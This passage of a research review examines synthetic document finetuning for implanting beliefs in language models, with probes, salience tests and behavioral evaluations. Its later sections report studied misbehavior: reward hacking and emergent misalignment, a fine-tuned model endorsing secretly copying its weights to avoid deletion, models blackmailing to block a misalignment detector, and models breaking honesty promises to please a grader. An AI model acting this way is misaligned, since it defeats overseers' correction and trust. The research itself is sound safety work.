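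By this measure, both SDF and prompting worked for most claims, though not the most egregious. The prompting result is a reason to be cautious about the probe, because the same prompted models gave up their claims under pressure. The activations may reflect what the model treats as true in the current conversation, which a prompt can change. When the researchers added the instruction to doubt the training, the probe's score fell more for the prompted models than for the SDF models. The probe also transferred poorly to statements written as ordinary chats, where it gave high scores even to the original model.

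### A probe that looks for the implants

Adversarial probes are a stricter test because their training data includes implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and added 20 topics on which the model had no extra training. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate true statements from false ones, labelling the implanted falsehoods as false, and then tested it on the topic left out. If a single direction marks implanted falsehoods in general, such a probe has a good chance of finding it.

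The probes distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They failed on the most plausible claims, including all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

A probe might distinguish the implanted false claims from other facts even if the model believes them, because the probe could be picking up traces of how the model learned them. The model learned the implanted claims from synthetic documents late in its training, and most other facts from web text much earlier. To control for this, the researchers also implanted 20 true claims using the same kind of documents. A probe that detected only synthetic text would have misclassified them. When the researchers left the true claims out, the probes caught more of the false claims about events before the cutoff, so synthetic training does leave a trace that a probe can use.

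Even with that control, the probe may detect something other than falsehood. The researchers broke the probe's direction down into simpler features. Some, as expected, respond to false statements or conspiracy theories, but others respond to hypothetical scenarios or to things that are normal and conventional. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than web text does, so the probe may partly have learned to classify unsurprising statements as true. A developer can make these words less frequent by telling the model that writes the documents not to present the news as surprising.

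Failing to find doubt with these probes also doesn't prove that the belief has changed. Each probe tests only a single direction, which is a very simple pattern, and a model could represent its doubts in a more complicated way that the probes would miss.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF needs a separate training run for each set of claims, which is slow for researchers who want to test how a model behaves under many false beliefs. The 2026 study *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* instead tries to train a single model to believe any claim inside a tag in its prompt.

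The researchers count a response as belief only if it acts on the claim and never mentions the tag or prompt as the source, even in the written reasoning. The original Qwen3-8B model met this standard on 9% of simple questions. After training on 100 claims, the rate for new claims was 65%, and after 10,000 claims it was 86%. All these claims came from the same generator as the training claims. After 4,000 training claims, the rate was about 60% on claims from two public datasets and 76% on the study's own claims.

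For causal implications and Fermi estimates, the main version of this model came close to ordinary SDF, except on claims about events after the cutoff. It fell short in other ways:

- In downstream tasks, it cited the prompt much more often than SDF models did.
- When a question took the real world for granted, such as one that named Ottawa as Canada's capital after the tag had said New York, SDF models kept to the false claim more often in every category.
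- SDF models also held out better when a user twice insisted that reliable sources said the opposite. In a separate run of this test on 80 claims, the prompt-trained model kept the claim in 47% of conversations and the original model in 0.6%.
- A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, acted on about 90% of claims but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

The result for the larger model is the most worrying, because it suggests that this model mostly followed the tag as an instruction.

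The researchers tried to fix the citations with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it acted on the claim without naming the prompt. Its scores rose, and on some tests it matched SDF. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before. In one failed run, the model scored 100% after its written reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing.

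They therefore looked inside the model with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations partway through the network into the words they make more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken" just after the model had read the claim:

| Model | Claim in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
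| SDF | False, the one it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF | False, one it was not trained on | 0.324 |
| Prompt-trained | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-trained | False | 0.013 |

The prompt-trained model showed no sign of registering the claim as false. Yet it gave up such claims in about half of the conversations where a user objected. Before reinforcement learning, its lens readings did not predict which claims it would give up. Training also reduced the falsity words for false statements that were in the system prompt but outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3. Some of the change may therefore be a general loss of the signal rather than belief in a particular claim.

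### The dispute over surface beliefs and trust

After Wang and colleagues published their SDF experiments in 2025, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that training models on falsehoods was a bad idea. Kulveit expected the beliefs to be brittle, because the false claim might change only the model's surface responses, while deeper parts of the model had already detected that the documents sounded synthetic. Kulveit compared this to Soviet party members, who learned the claims in *Pravda* and repeated them when the situation called for it, without necessarily believing them. A model that reflected on its implanted claims might recognize many of them as lies.

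Sam Marks, a co-author of both Wang and colleagues' and Slocum and colleagues' work, answered that brittleness was a question for experiments. The training documents look like web pages and contain no conversations, so they don't teach the assistant to recite a claim, but the assistant still asserts it. When the researchers told a model about the technique and asked what was true, it kept giving the implanted answers. Kulveit replied that there was already evidence of brittleness, since some models had been trained to say that they have no goals, and users could sometimes lead them to doubt it.

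The later experiments support each side for different claims. The model kept affirming plausible claims through the critique, the debate and longer reasoning, and the adversarial probes failed to detect some of them. That is hard to reconcile with a superficial response. The results for the cube law of gravity largely matched Kulveit's prediction, because the model recognized the law as false as soon as someone asked it to look for errors.

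Kulveit's other objection was about trust. Pretraining data and users' messages already contain lies and propaganda, but developers control fine-tuning and use it to guide the model. Kulveit argued that putting falsehoods in fine-tuning data sets developer and model against each other and could make models paranoid. Kulveit also objected to lying on moral grounds.

Marks thought this mattered mainly for models with many users, and proposed a disclosure policy for them. The developer would tell the model that its training included some false information on a certain subject, without saying which claims were false. Marks compared this to a virology professor who tells students on the first day that the course contains some deliberate errors, included to hinder anyone who wants to build a weapon. Most students would not feel betrayed, and they would still trust the professor on other subjects.

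Kulveit still worried that disclosure would show the model that even its most trusted source of information was unreliable, and that it might start to doubt everything it learned from that source. The line between research models and public ones is also hard to maintain because good experiments imitate real use, so a public model could suspect that it was in an experiment. Marks accepted that this was a real uncertainty, especially for anyone hoping to make agreements with AI systems that depend on the systems trusting what people tell them.

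Slocum and colleagues later tested one part of this. They trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a public description of SDF before implanting claims in it. Separately, they put the description in the prompts of models that already had implanted claims. Neither reduced belief in the claims. General knowledge of the method therefore doesn't seem to stop it from working, so a developer could probably disclose its use without making it ineffective. But the result also weakens the case for disclosure as a protection, because a warning doesn't help a model correct its false beliefs if it can't work out which ones are false. The tests did not measure whether the model trusted its developers less, which was Kulveit's main concern.

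Another commenter doubted that conversations could ever show whether a powerful, situationally aware model believes an implanted claim, and proposed a harder test. Researchers would implant 100 false claims, use 50 of them to train the model to distinguish true claims from false ones, and then test whether it could identify the other 50 as false. The training strongly rewards the model for using any knowledge it has of which claims are false. If it did no better than chance on the other 50, that would be much stronger evidence of belief than a debate.

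The adversarial probe is a weaker version of this proposal, because it trains only a simple classifier and leaves the model unchanged. Claims that the probe detects would presumably fail the full test, while the eight it missed might pass or fail. A failure would need the same caution as before, since the model could detect implanted claims by recognizing traces of synthetic text. The training examples should therefore include implanted claims that are true.

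### Which objections lapse for true information

The moral objection mostly does not apply when a developer trains a model on real news. Telling a model that Andy Burnham is prime minister does not deceive it, and the developer can disclose everything about the training, including the claim. The objection still applies to false details in the documents, such as an invented quotation from Burnham, even if the documents describe a true event.

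The worry about reflection also mostly goes away when all the implants are true. A model that checks Burnham's appointment against other news from after July 2026 finds support for it, whereas checking the cube law against what it knows about orbits reveals contradictions. A model trained to pick out its false implants, as has been proposed, would have none to find.

A model trained on paraphrases may still have learned only a surface response. It can name Burnham and still miscount the prime ministers, so developers need to test it with tasks, implications and estimates as much as researchers do. If the same developer uses synthetic documents for both true news and deliberate falsehoods, a future model might also learn that such documents are often false and doubt the true ones. Current models show little sign of this, since even explicit disclaimers failed to stop them from learning plausible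 claims.

The tests of resistance need a different standard, because a model should be able to give up a true belief about who holds an office when the office changes hands. If a search returns an undated article that calls Starmer the prime minister, the model should keep answering Burnham. If the search returns an official announcement that someone has succeeded Burnham, the model should change its answer. Slocum and colleagues' search experiment suggests that many models would accept the page in both cases, so a developer should test both.

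## Checking for effects on unrelated answers

A model that learns that Andy Burnham is prime minister should change some answers to questions that don't mention the appointment. For example, it should no longer name him as the current mayor of Greater Manchester. This spread to other answers is wanted because it follows from the new fact. Spread is unwanted if the model also names Burnham as prime minister of Canada, or brings him up when a user asks about kitchen cabinets.

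An evaluator has to measure both the unwanted spread and the strength of the belief, since some ways of reducing the spread also weaken the belief. The evaluator also needs separate tests for higher loss on general text and for errors about facts the model previously got right. Kaplan and colleagues link these errors to overlap between the old and new subjects.

### Which related answers change

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* measured spread with its truth classifier, on the same scale from 0 to 1. For each of its three false claims, it scored 20 statements that the claim makes more likely and 20 unrelated ones. If astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024, for example, schools are more likely to have updated their science lessons in 2025. The average changes after training were:

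| False claim | 3B model: claim | 3B model: consequences | 8B model: claim | 8B model: consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking advice | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| New dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics depends on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The smaller model's scores also changed for unrelated statements, such as one about whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. The larger model's scores for those statements mostly didn't change, but for two of the three claims, its scores for the consequences didn't rise either. Some of the consequences follow only loosely from the claim, so a small change in their scores may be appropriate.

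### How a surprising word spreads

Training on a single short text can have unwanted effects on a model's unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on a fanciful passage about hurricanes that ended by linking joy with the color vermilion. The model then used "vermilion" to describe sand, polluted water and human skin, an effect the researchers call priming.

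They tested 1,320 texts, which ranged from true facts to scrambled words. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, all of them colors, places, jobs or foods. While a model was going through ordinary training, they replaced one of the eight examples in each batch with the same text, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then gave the model unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is", and calculated

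$$S_{\text{prime}}=\text{average over openings of}\ \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid\text{opening})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid\text{opening})}$$

A score of 1 means no change on average. Because the score is a ratio, a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but will still hardly ever appear. The keywords did appear more often in generated text, though, sometimes replacing answers the model had strongly favored. Priming was much weaker for openings on a different theme, such as jobs after a text about a color.

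The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in a training text before training on that text. Priming occurred when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, with very little above that. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. All 110 texts for a given keyword shared the same test openings, so differences in how rare the keywords were can't explain the pattern among those texts.

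A likely explanation is that a surprising word requires a larger change to the model. A keyword with a probability of 0.00001 adds about 11.5 to the loss, compared with 2.3 for one with a probability of 0.1. Priming rose together with memorization of the text over the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, so the cause remains unknown. Just three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern in PaLM 2.

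Sun and colleagues found two remedies for priming. The "stepping-stone" method rewrites a text to make the keyword less surprising. For example, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion becomes a sentence that first describes them as a bright red-orange, then gives "vermilion" as the more accurate word. The researchers tried this on the 48 texts that had caused the most priming. The other remedy undoes the largest 8% of the weight changes after training and keeps the rest.

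| Median reduction in priming | PaLM 2 | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone rewriting | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Undoing the largest 8% of changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

Both remedies left memorization largely intact. It is odd that the second one did, because keeping only the largest 15% of the changes had preserved both memorization and priming. The large changes therefore seem sufficient but not necessary for memorizing a text. Memorization here means only that the model still predicts the keyword at the end of the original text, so it is unclear whether it could use the fact in other tasks.

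A developer could apply the stepping-stone method to news by describing Burnham as the former mayor of Greater Manchester before giving his name. The developer could find which documents need this by checking the original model's probability for "Burnham" at each mention. However, the name will stop being surprising early in a run of thousands of documents, and Sun and colleagues studied only one or two texts at a time.

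### Bringing up the claim too often

Thousands of documents about one claim can make a model mention it far too often. Slocum and colleagues measured this salience with three groups of questions. One of their false claims was that the drug Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval from the US drug regulator. The questions for this claim included:

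- **Closely related:** how the regulator evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases.
- **Distantly related:** what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy.
- **Unrelated, with trigger words:** how to make committee votes moving in a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson.

Any reference to Relyvrio or the committee vote counted as a mention, accurate or not. Models trained on synthetic documents alone mentioned the implanted topics much more often than the original model. Some named the topic when the researchers told them they had recently been trained on something false and asked what it was. They named it about as often when the question said "true" instead, so they were producing the topic that came up most readily rather than detecting a falsehood.

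The researchers then compared several remedies:

| Change to training | Effect on mentions | Cost in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Add an equal number of web pages | Fewer | Small |
| Add web pages and a masked tag | Fewer still, especially on distant questions | Small |
| Add web pages and penalize drift from the original model on them | Fewer, but less effective than the tag | Minimal |
| Use 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 | Far fewer | Large |

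The drift penalty, known as KL regularization, uses the same measure of drift as self-distillation. The researchers tested it only on a small Qwen3 model, where it needed a very large weight of 100 to 1,000 in the loss. They also tried longer masked openings, such as a summary of the document or its first third. Some variants weakened belief, and the short tag gave a good balance.

Even with the tag and web pages, the models mentioned the claim somewhat more often than the original model did. They often mentioned it when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, because the synthetic documents had so often described it as surprising.

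### Why the masked tag works

Suppose that a share $s$ of the training documents is about Relyvrio, and that a document's first words give no clue to its topic. The loss is lowest when the model assigns probability $s$ to Relyvrio as the topic. With synthetic documents alone, $s$ is 1, so the model learns to predict Relyvrio after any opening. Adding an equal number of web pages lowers $s$ to one half, which is still much too high for ordinary use.

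Every tagged document is about Relyvrio and almost no untagged one is, so the model can learn to expect the topic only after the tag. Users' messages don't contain the tag, but if a user asks about Relyvrio, the question introduces the topic, and the model can use what it learned from the documents.

This also explains why the tag works best with web pages. Without them, every training document has the tag, so the model never learns what to do when the tag is missing. When Slocum and colleagues removed the web pages but kept the tag, mentions increased.

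Masking the tag keeps the model from learning to write it. If the tag counted towards the loss, the model would learn to start half of its documents with it and then write about Relyvrio. In the experiments, training on the tag also weakened the model's belief, particularly on questions about the claim's consequences. The reason is unclear.

### Traces on unrelated text

A model's activations can show unwanted spread even when its answers look normal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents about false claims. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations:

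$$\bar\delta_j=\text{average over texts of}\ \big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}-h_j^{\text{original}}\big)$$

The activation differences were related to the fine-tuning even though the web text was not. The researchers used a tool to translate the differences into words, and at the most revealing position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic. They also added a multiple of the difference back into a model trained on false baking advice. When they asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to describe a method for baking cakes.

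An investigating agent built on GPT-5 used these results to guess what each model had been trained on. After asking the models five questions, it identified at least the broad topic in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

The researchers suspect a form of overfitting, because a model whose training documents all share a topic can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models. On web text, it fell in two of them, so the trace had been making their predictions worse. The result for the third, a Gemma model, was unclear because similar replacements in other directions also disrupted it.

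Mixing in other text helped here too, and even one web page for every ten synthetic documents reduced the traces considerably. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it removed them almost entirely but also weakened the implanted belief. The belief weakened less in the other two models. Slocum and colleagues saw little weakening with equal amounts of web text in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Because the effect on the belief varies, a developer should measure it for the particular model.

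A change in activations is not enough to show a harmful side effect. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained five models with LoRA on either correct or incorrect answers. A control experiment showed that LoRA training strongly affects the activations whatever the data contains. An evaluator therefore needs to compare the model with a second one trained the same way on different text.

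### Telling true from false and real from invented

Training on a false claim may also make it harder to distinguish true statements from false ones on other subjects. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this with 40 simple statements, such as that the Great Wall is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. It measured the gap between the classifier's average score for true statements and its average for false ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

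| Fine-tuning data | Number of examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.88 |
| False baking advice | 40,000 | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.73 |
| False claim about mathematics | 80,000 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking conversations | 80,000 | 0.88 |
| Helpful assistant conversations | 80,000 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | 80,000 | 0.75 |

The gap also shrank in the 3-billion-parameter model, from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79. Fitting a new classifier after training did not remove the effect.

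The study attributes the damage to the false facts, but in a control, training on ordinary mathematics problems reduced the gap by 0.13, nearly as much as the average of 0.15 for the false claims. An unfamiliar subject or style may therefore account for much of the effect. In the larger model, but not the smaller one, the gap also shrank more with more synthetic documents. Synthetic documents about a true claim would have been a better control. The study used 40 statements and two small models, so it gives a reason to run this test but doesn't reliably estimate the damage.

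*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used a related test from earlier work by Nutter and colleagues. The test gives the model the text "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and measures how probable "real" is compared with "fictional". The score is the average probability of "real" for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the model doesn't distinguish between the two groups. Some of the fictional names are famous, and others are newly invented, such as a mineral called orrenite.

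Models trained with SDF on one false claim lost much of this ability, while their scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics barely changed. The model trained to believe claims in its prompt kept most of the ability. The SDF models may have lost it because their training documents present made-up people and institutes as real, which could teach a model to accept unfamiliar names. True news also contains unfamiliar names, so a developer should test for this loss even if every document is accurate.

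### Changes in period and character

Narrow training data can also change the period that a model's answers seem to come from. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that models trained on outdated bird names answered other questions as if it were an earlier century. A plausible explanation is that old bird names usually appear in old books, so training on them made other features of old text more likely. A developer who replays old text without dates could in principle cause a mild version of this problem.

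Training a model to give answers it still represents as false may have a more serious effect on its unrelated answers. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They asked it unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful or deceptive attitudes. After training on slightly wrong mathematics answers, 4% of its replies were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most obviously wrong ones.

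They also trained models on one false version of each of 12 recent events, using two datasets per event. One came from instructions to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other described a coherent world in which that outcome had happened. The coherent dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Across events, misalignment was higher when a truth probe still favored the real outcome more strongly after training. A filter for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, so screening the data would not have given a warning.

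SDF, which starts from a universe context, resembles the coherent version. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that true updates carry the same risk if they contradict what a model already believes. Their experiments do not test this directly, because they use events for which the original model already preferred the true outcome. The risk is probably low for a plausible change of prime minister and higher for news to which the model assigns a very low probability.

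A model can learn a false claim from accurate figures if the wording around them is misleading. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on Facebook posts with a misleading claim about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The misleading wording led models to say that people had been arrested for arson, even when the posts did not inflate the number of arrests. Evaluators should therefore check for false claims that the documents imply, as well as those they state.

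### A test set to run before and after training

The evaluator should give the same prompts to the original model, the updated model and a control model fine-tuned on the same number of documents about something familiar and true. If the updated and control models change in the same way, the cause is probably fine-tuning in general and not the new fact. For the update about Burnham, the prompts could be:

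| Prompts | What to compare |
|---|---|
| 50 questions whose answers should change, such as how many prime ministers there have been since 2016 | Correct answers |
| 50 similar questions whose answers should stay the same, such as who leads Canada or who was British prime minister in 2025 | Answers that changed |
| 300 unrelated requests, some with trigger words such as "cabinet" or "Manchester" | Mentions of Burnham, and length of answers |
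| 20 openings such as "The head of the committee is" | Probability of "Burnham" |
| 24 real and 24 invented names | Difference in the probability of "real" |
| 50 questions about daily life and recent inventions, with no dates | Answers that fit the wrong period |
| 50 open questions about power, honesty and the role of AI | Misaligned answers |

Recording answer length is useful because it is easy to measure, and a large change can be a sign that an answer may have become wrong. Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models failed on fewer than 20% of the questions that the original models had answered correctly when the new answer was within 25% of the original's length, and much more often when it was far shorter or longer.

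Fixed questions can only reveal effects that someone has thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for others. One language model reads pairs of answers from before and after a change and describes how they differ. A second model then uses that description to judge which version wrote each answer in a new set. The method keeps only descriptions that pass a statistical test, and it costs about nine cents per description tried.

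Researchers applied this comparison to a Llama model after ten direct weight edits, one of which involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model often drifted into writing about the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. A standard benchmark of yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. The evaluator should therefore let the models write full answers to the 300 unrelated requests and run the comparison on those answers.

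Detecting rare effects takes many prompts. If none of the 300 answers mentions Burnham, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an assistant that answers a million unrelated questions a day would mention Burnham in about 10,000 of its answers.

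## Whether the belief guides actions and later learning

A model may name Andy Burnham as prime minister, defend the answer in a debate, and still put Keir Starmer's name on a draft letter to the prime minister. It may also fail to use the fact when it learns something new. Suppose a developer later trains the model on a November 2026 article that says the prime minister opened a hospital in Leeds but doesn't name him. If the earlier update worked well, the model should be able to answer that Burnham opened the hospital.

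### Acting on a belief

The models Slocum and colleagues trained used most of the implanted claims, such as the false baking temperature, when doing tasks. Experiments on more contentious subjects have found much smaller effects on behavior.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on conversations expressing liberal or conservative views with models fine-tuned on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training on the conversations changed the models' answers most on direct political questions and less on broader questions about the world, but it also changed their results on a task that tests for gender bias. Training on the documents changed the tone of the models' answers about the three subjects, but not their behavior on tasks or their answers to loosely related questions.

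The researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs learned from documents. The subjects and tasks also differed, so the format of the data may not be the only reason. A conversation can also show a model behavior that it would have to infer from a document about factory farming.

A forum experiment on the moral status of AI found a similar limit. The experimenter fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about a fictional report from 2027, which concludes that 11 advanced AI systems with long-term memory are moral persons, whose interests others have to respect. The model scored highly on Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief. But on 50 short questions about an AI that had stolen money from its user, 38% of the model's answers sided with the AI, up from almost none before training.

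An auditing model then tested the fine-tuned model in seven longer scenarios, about five times each. In an interview about AI welfare, it called itself a moral person, although the report was about other systems. In one conversation it approved of secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. But in five workplace scenarios it behaved much like the original model, even when the task was to delete another AI's memory or to divide a scarce resource between a human and an AI. The remaining scenario showed little about the belief, because the fine-tuned model had started making up tool calls.

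The wording of a request seemed to determine whether the belief had any effect. When a user asked about deleting an annoying language model, the fine-tuned model replied sympathetically and raised no moral objection. It referred to the report and took the other model's interests into account only after the user called that model a "long-horizon agent", the documents' term for such systems.

A claim about baking temperature is easier to act on than one about moral status. Recipes include a temperature, so a model that believes the right temperature is 450°F can write that number. To act on a fact about factory farming when planning a menu, the model would have to recall it unprompted and then treat it as a reason to choose different dishes. If the model's behavior does not change, it may still hold the belief strongly but fail to recall it or see no reason to act on it.

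### Recalling the fact during a task

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in early experiments gave the implanted answer to direct questions but often did not use it in tasks. Leaving out the masked tag and the ordinary web pages improved recall in tasks, though it stayed low on some.

*Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2026), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes other remedies. One is to write documents about situations close to the task. A general document about the programming style European regulators prefer may not affect how a model rewrites a web server, but a document about that kind of job may affect it. The most effective remedy was to put prompts from the test at the start of the training documents, but this made some models produce text that resembled web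 pages and perform badly as assistants.

These remedies conflict with the precautions against salience, the tag and the web pages, which may also keep a model from recalling Burnham when he is relevant to a task. The usual precautions are probably safe for a request to write a letter to Downing Street, because the request is a strong cue. But a change in tax law should affect advice about a family budget even when the request never mentions tax, so the developer may need documents about family budgets.

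### Having a reason to act

Højmark and colleagues' main experiment suggests that a belief's effect also depends on what earlier training has led the model to pursue. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from two points in a reinforcement learning (RL) run that included no safety training. In RL, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

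The researchers made two copies of the model at each point. They fine-tuned one on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the models could not simply copy the behavior. A coding test then made each model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the task. The models broke the promise at these rates:

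| Point in RL | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents had their effect by making it more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

In related tests of coding style, beliefs about the grader gained influence during RL, while beliefs about users, OpenAI's leadership and European law had about the same influence throughout. This suggests that the later model was not just better at recalling the documents, and it fits the researchers' conclusion that RL made the model more responsive to what it believes a grader wants. The models in the ICML study may likewise have learned the facts about factory farming without having a reason to apply them.

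First-person training data may affect behavior more directly. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models to react as an ordinary person with a certain belief would, in conversations with a counsellor. The shift in belief was 44% to 88% as large in other settings as in those conversations. In most of the tests, models that believed they were worthless were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need than models with the opposite belief. For other pairs of negative and positive beliefs, the difference was only 3.9 to 7.9 points. However, confidence, trust and giving up on hard problems changed with any negative belief, so some of the effect on behavior was not specific to one belief.

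### Using a belief to control later training

In *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), Arun Jose and Julian Stastny tested whether an implanted belief can control what a model learns afterwards. Their experiment was about reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the test. For example, a program can exit before the checks on its output run, so none of them fails.

Models that learn reward hacking in RL can also develop emergent misalignment, meaning that they start to behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by cooperating with malicious users or undermining human oversight. Earlier work had found that inoculation prompting, which presents reward hacking as acceptable in the training prompt, lets a model learn to hack without becoming misaligned more broadly. Jose and Stastny asked whether synthetic documents could provide the same protection in advance, so that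 it would also work during training that the developer doesn't control.

Their roughly 56,000 documents present reward hacking as a way for AI systems to help developers find and fix flaws. One is a magazine article from a fictional 2035 about how the practice became a foundation of AI safety. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, with the usual tag and an equal number of web pages.

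The resulting model passed the belief tests, expressing the new view much more often than the original model in direct answers, in related tasks, and when the researchers told it to doubt its training or argued against the view. It also rated examples of reward hacking from the later RL more favorably, whether the researchers presented them as its own work or another model's.

The RL used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a model usually had to hack the tests to pass. The prompt described two ways to hack them. Jose and Stastny ran this training four times on the model with the implanted belief and five times on the original model. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from an auditing model's simulated conversations and tasks. The other two were how often the model tried to stop the installation of a system for detecting misalignment, for example by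 blackmail, and how often it framed a colleague for breaking the law.

The documents made misalignment worse. The four runs that started from the model with the implanted belief ended with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five that started from the original model. If the documents made no difference, the chance that those four runs would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126, or about 0.8%, because there are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine.

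An instruction in the training prompt did keep the original model's misalignment close to that of models that never learned to hack, even though the model still learned to hack. Instructions also protected the model with the implanted belief from misalignment, although one of the two wordings worked unreliably.

Part of the gap was there before RL. The fine-tuned model already behaved badly in about 90% of attempts at the scenario with the detection system, while the original almost never did. Jose and Stastny are not sure why, and they note that critics have called this type of scenario unrealistic. Without it, the average scores were:

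| Starting model | Before RL | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With implanted belief | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Learning to hack therefore raised misalignment about four times as much in the model with the implanted belief. When the researchers fixed the flaws in the tests, RL raised that model's score by only 0.036, so most of the increase came from learning to hack.

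The model with the implanted belief also learned to hack sooner, which might seem to have given it more practice. The form of RL that Jose and Stastny used makes this unlikely. It compares several answers to the same problem and gives answer $i$ the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. Once every answer hacks successfully, all the scores are equal, the weights are zero and the model stops changing. Both models reached a hacking rate of nearly 100%, and misalignment in the model with the implanted belief stayed level after that.

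### Adding an association and overriding one

In a second experiment, documents of the same kind did control later learning. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents in which AI systems that reward-hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model was fine-tuned on these documents and then learned to reward-hack through RL, it gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical judgments much more often. Neither the documents nor the RL had this effect alone.

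Jose and Stastny attribute the two results to what Llama had already learned. It had no strong association between reward hacking and consequentialism, so the documents only had to add one. But pretraining had presumably taught it to associate reward hacking with bad behavior, and the first set of documents had to override that association. Those documents contained about 200 million tokens, compared with hundreds of billions or trillions in pretraining.

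This explains why the documents might fail to help, but not why they did harm. If they had been too weak to change the association between reward hacking and misalignment, learning to hack should have raised misalignment by about the same amount in both models. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents, despite praising reward hacking, strengthened that association.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) show how that could happen in *Negation Neglect*. They fine-tuned models on documents about false claims, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres. They put long warnings that the claim was false before and after each document. Belief in the claims still rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, almost as high as the 92.4% reached without the warnings.

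The models mostly learned a denial correctly when it was in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". In one such experiment, however, a model was trained on sentences denying that an invented man was a dentist. In open answers it said he was not a dentist, but it still sometimes wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank. The model had learned both the denial and an association between the man and dentistry.

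Jose and Stastny's sample article likewise denies that reward hacking is a symptom of misalignment, and so mentions the two together. A model trained on thousands of such texts could learn to praise reward hacking and also associate it more closely with misalignment. Researchers could test this by removing every mention of misalignment from the documents or by excluding those words from the training loss. When Mayne and colleagues excluded words about dentistry from the loss, the rate of "dentist" answers fell from 7% to 1.6%.

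### Other explanations

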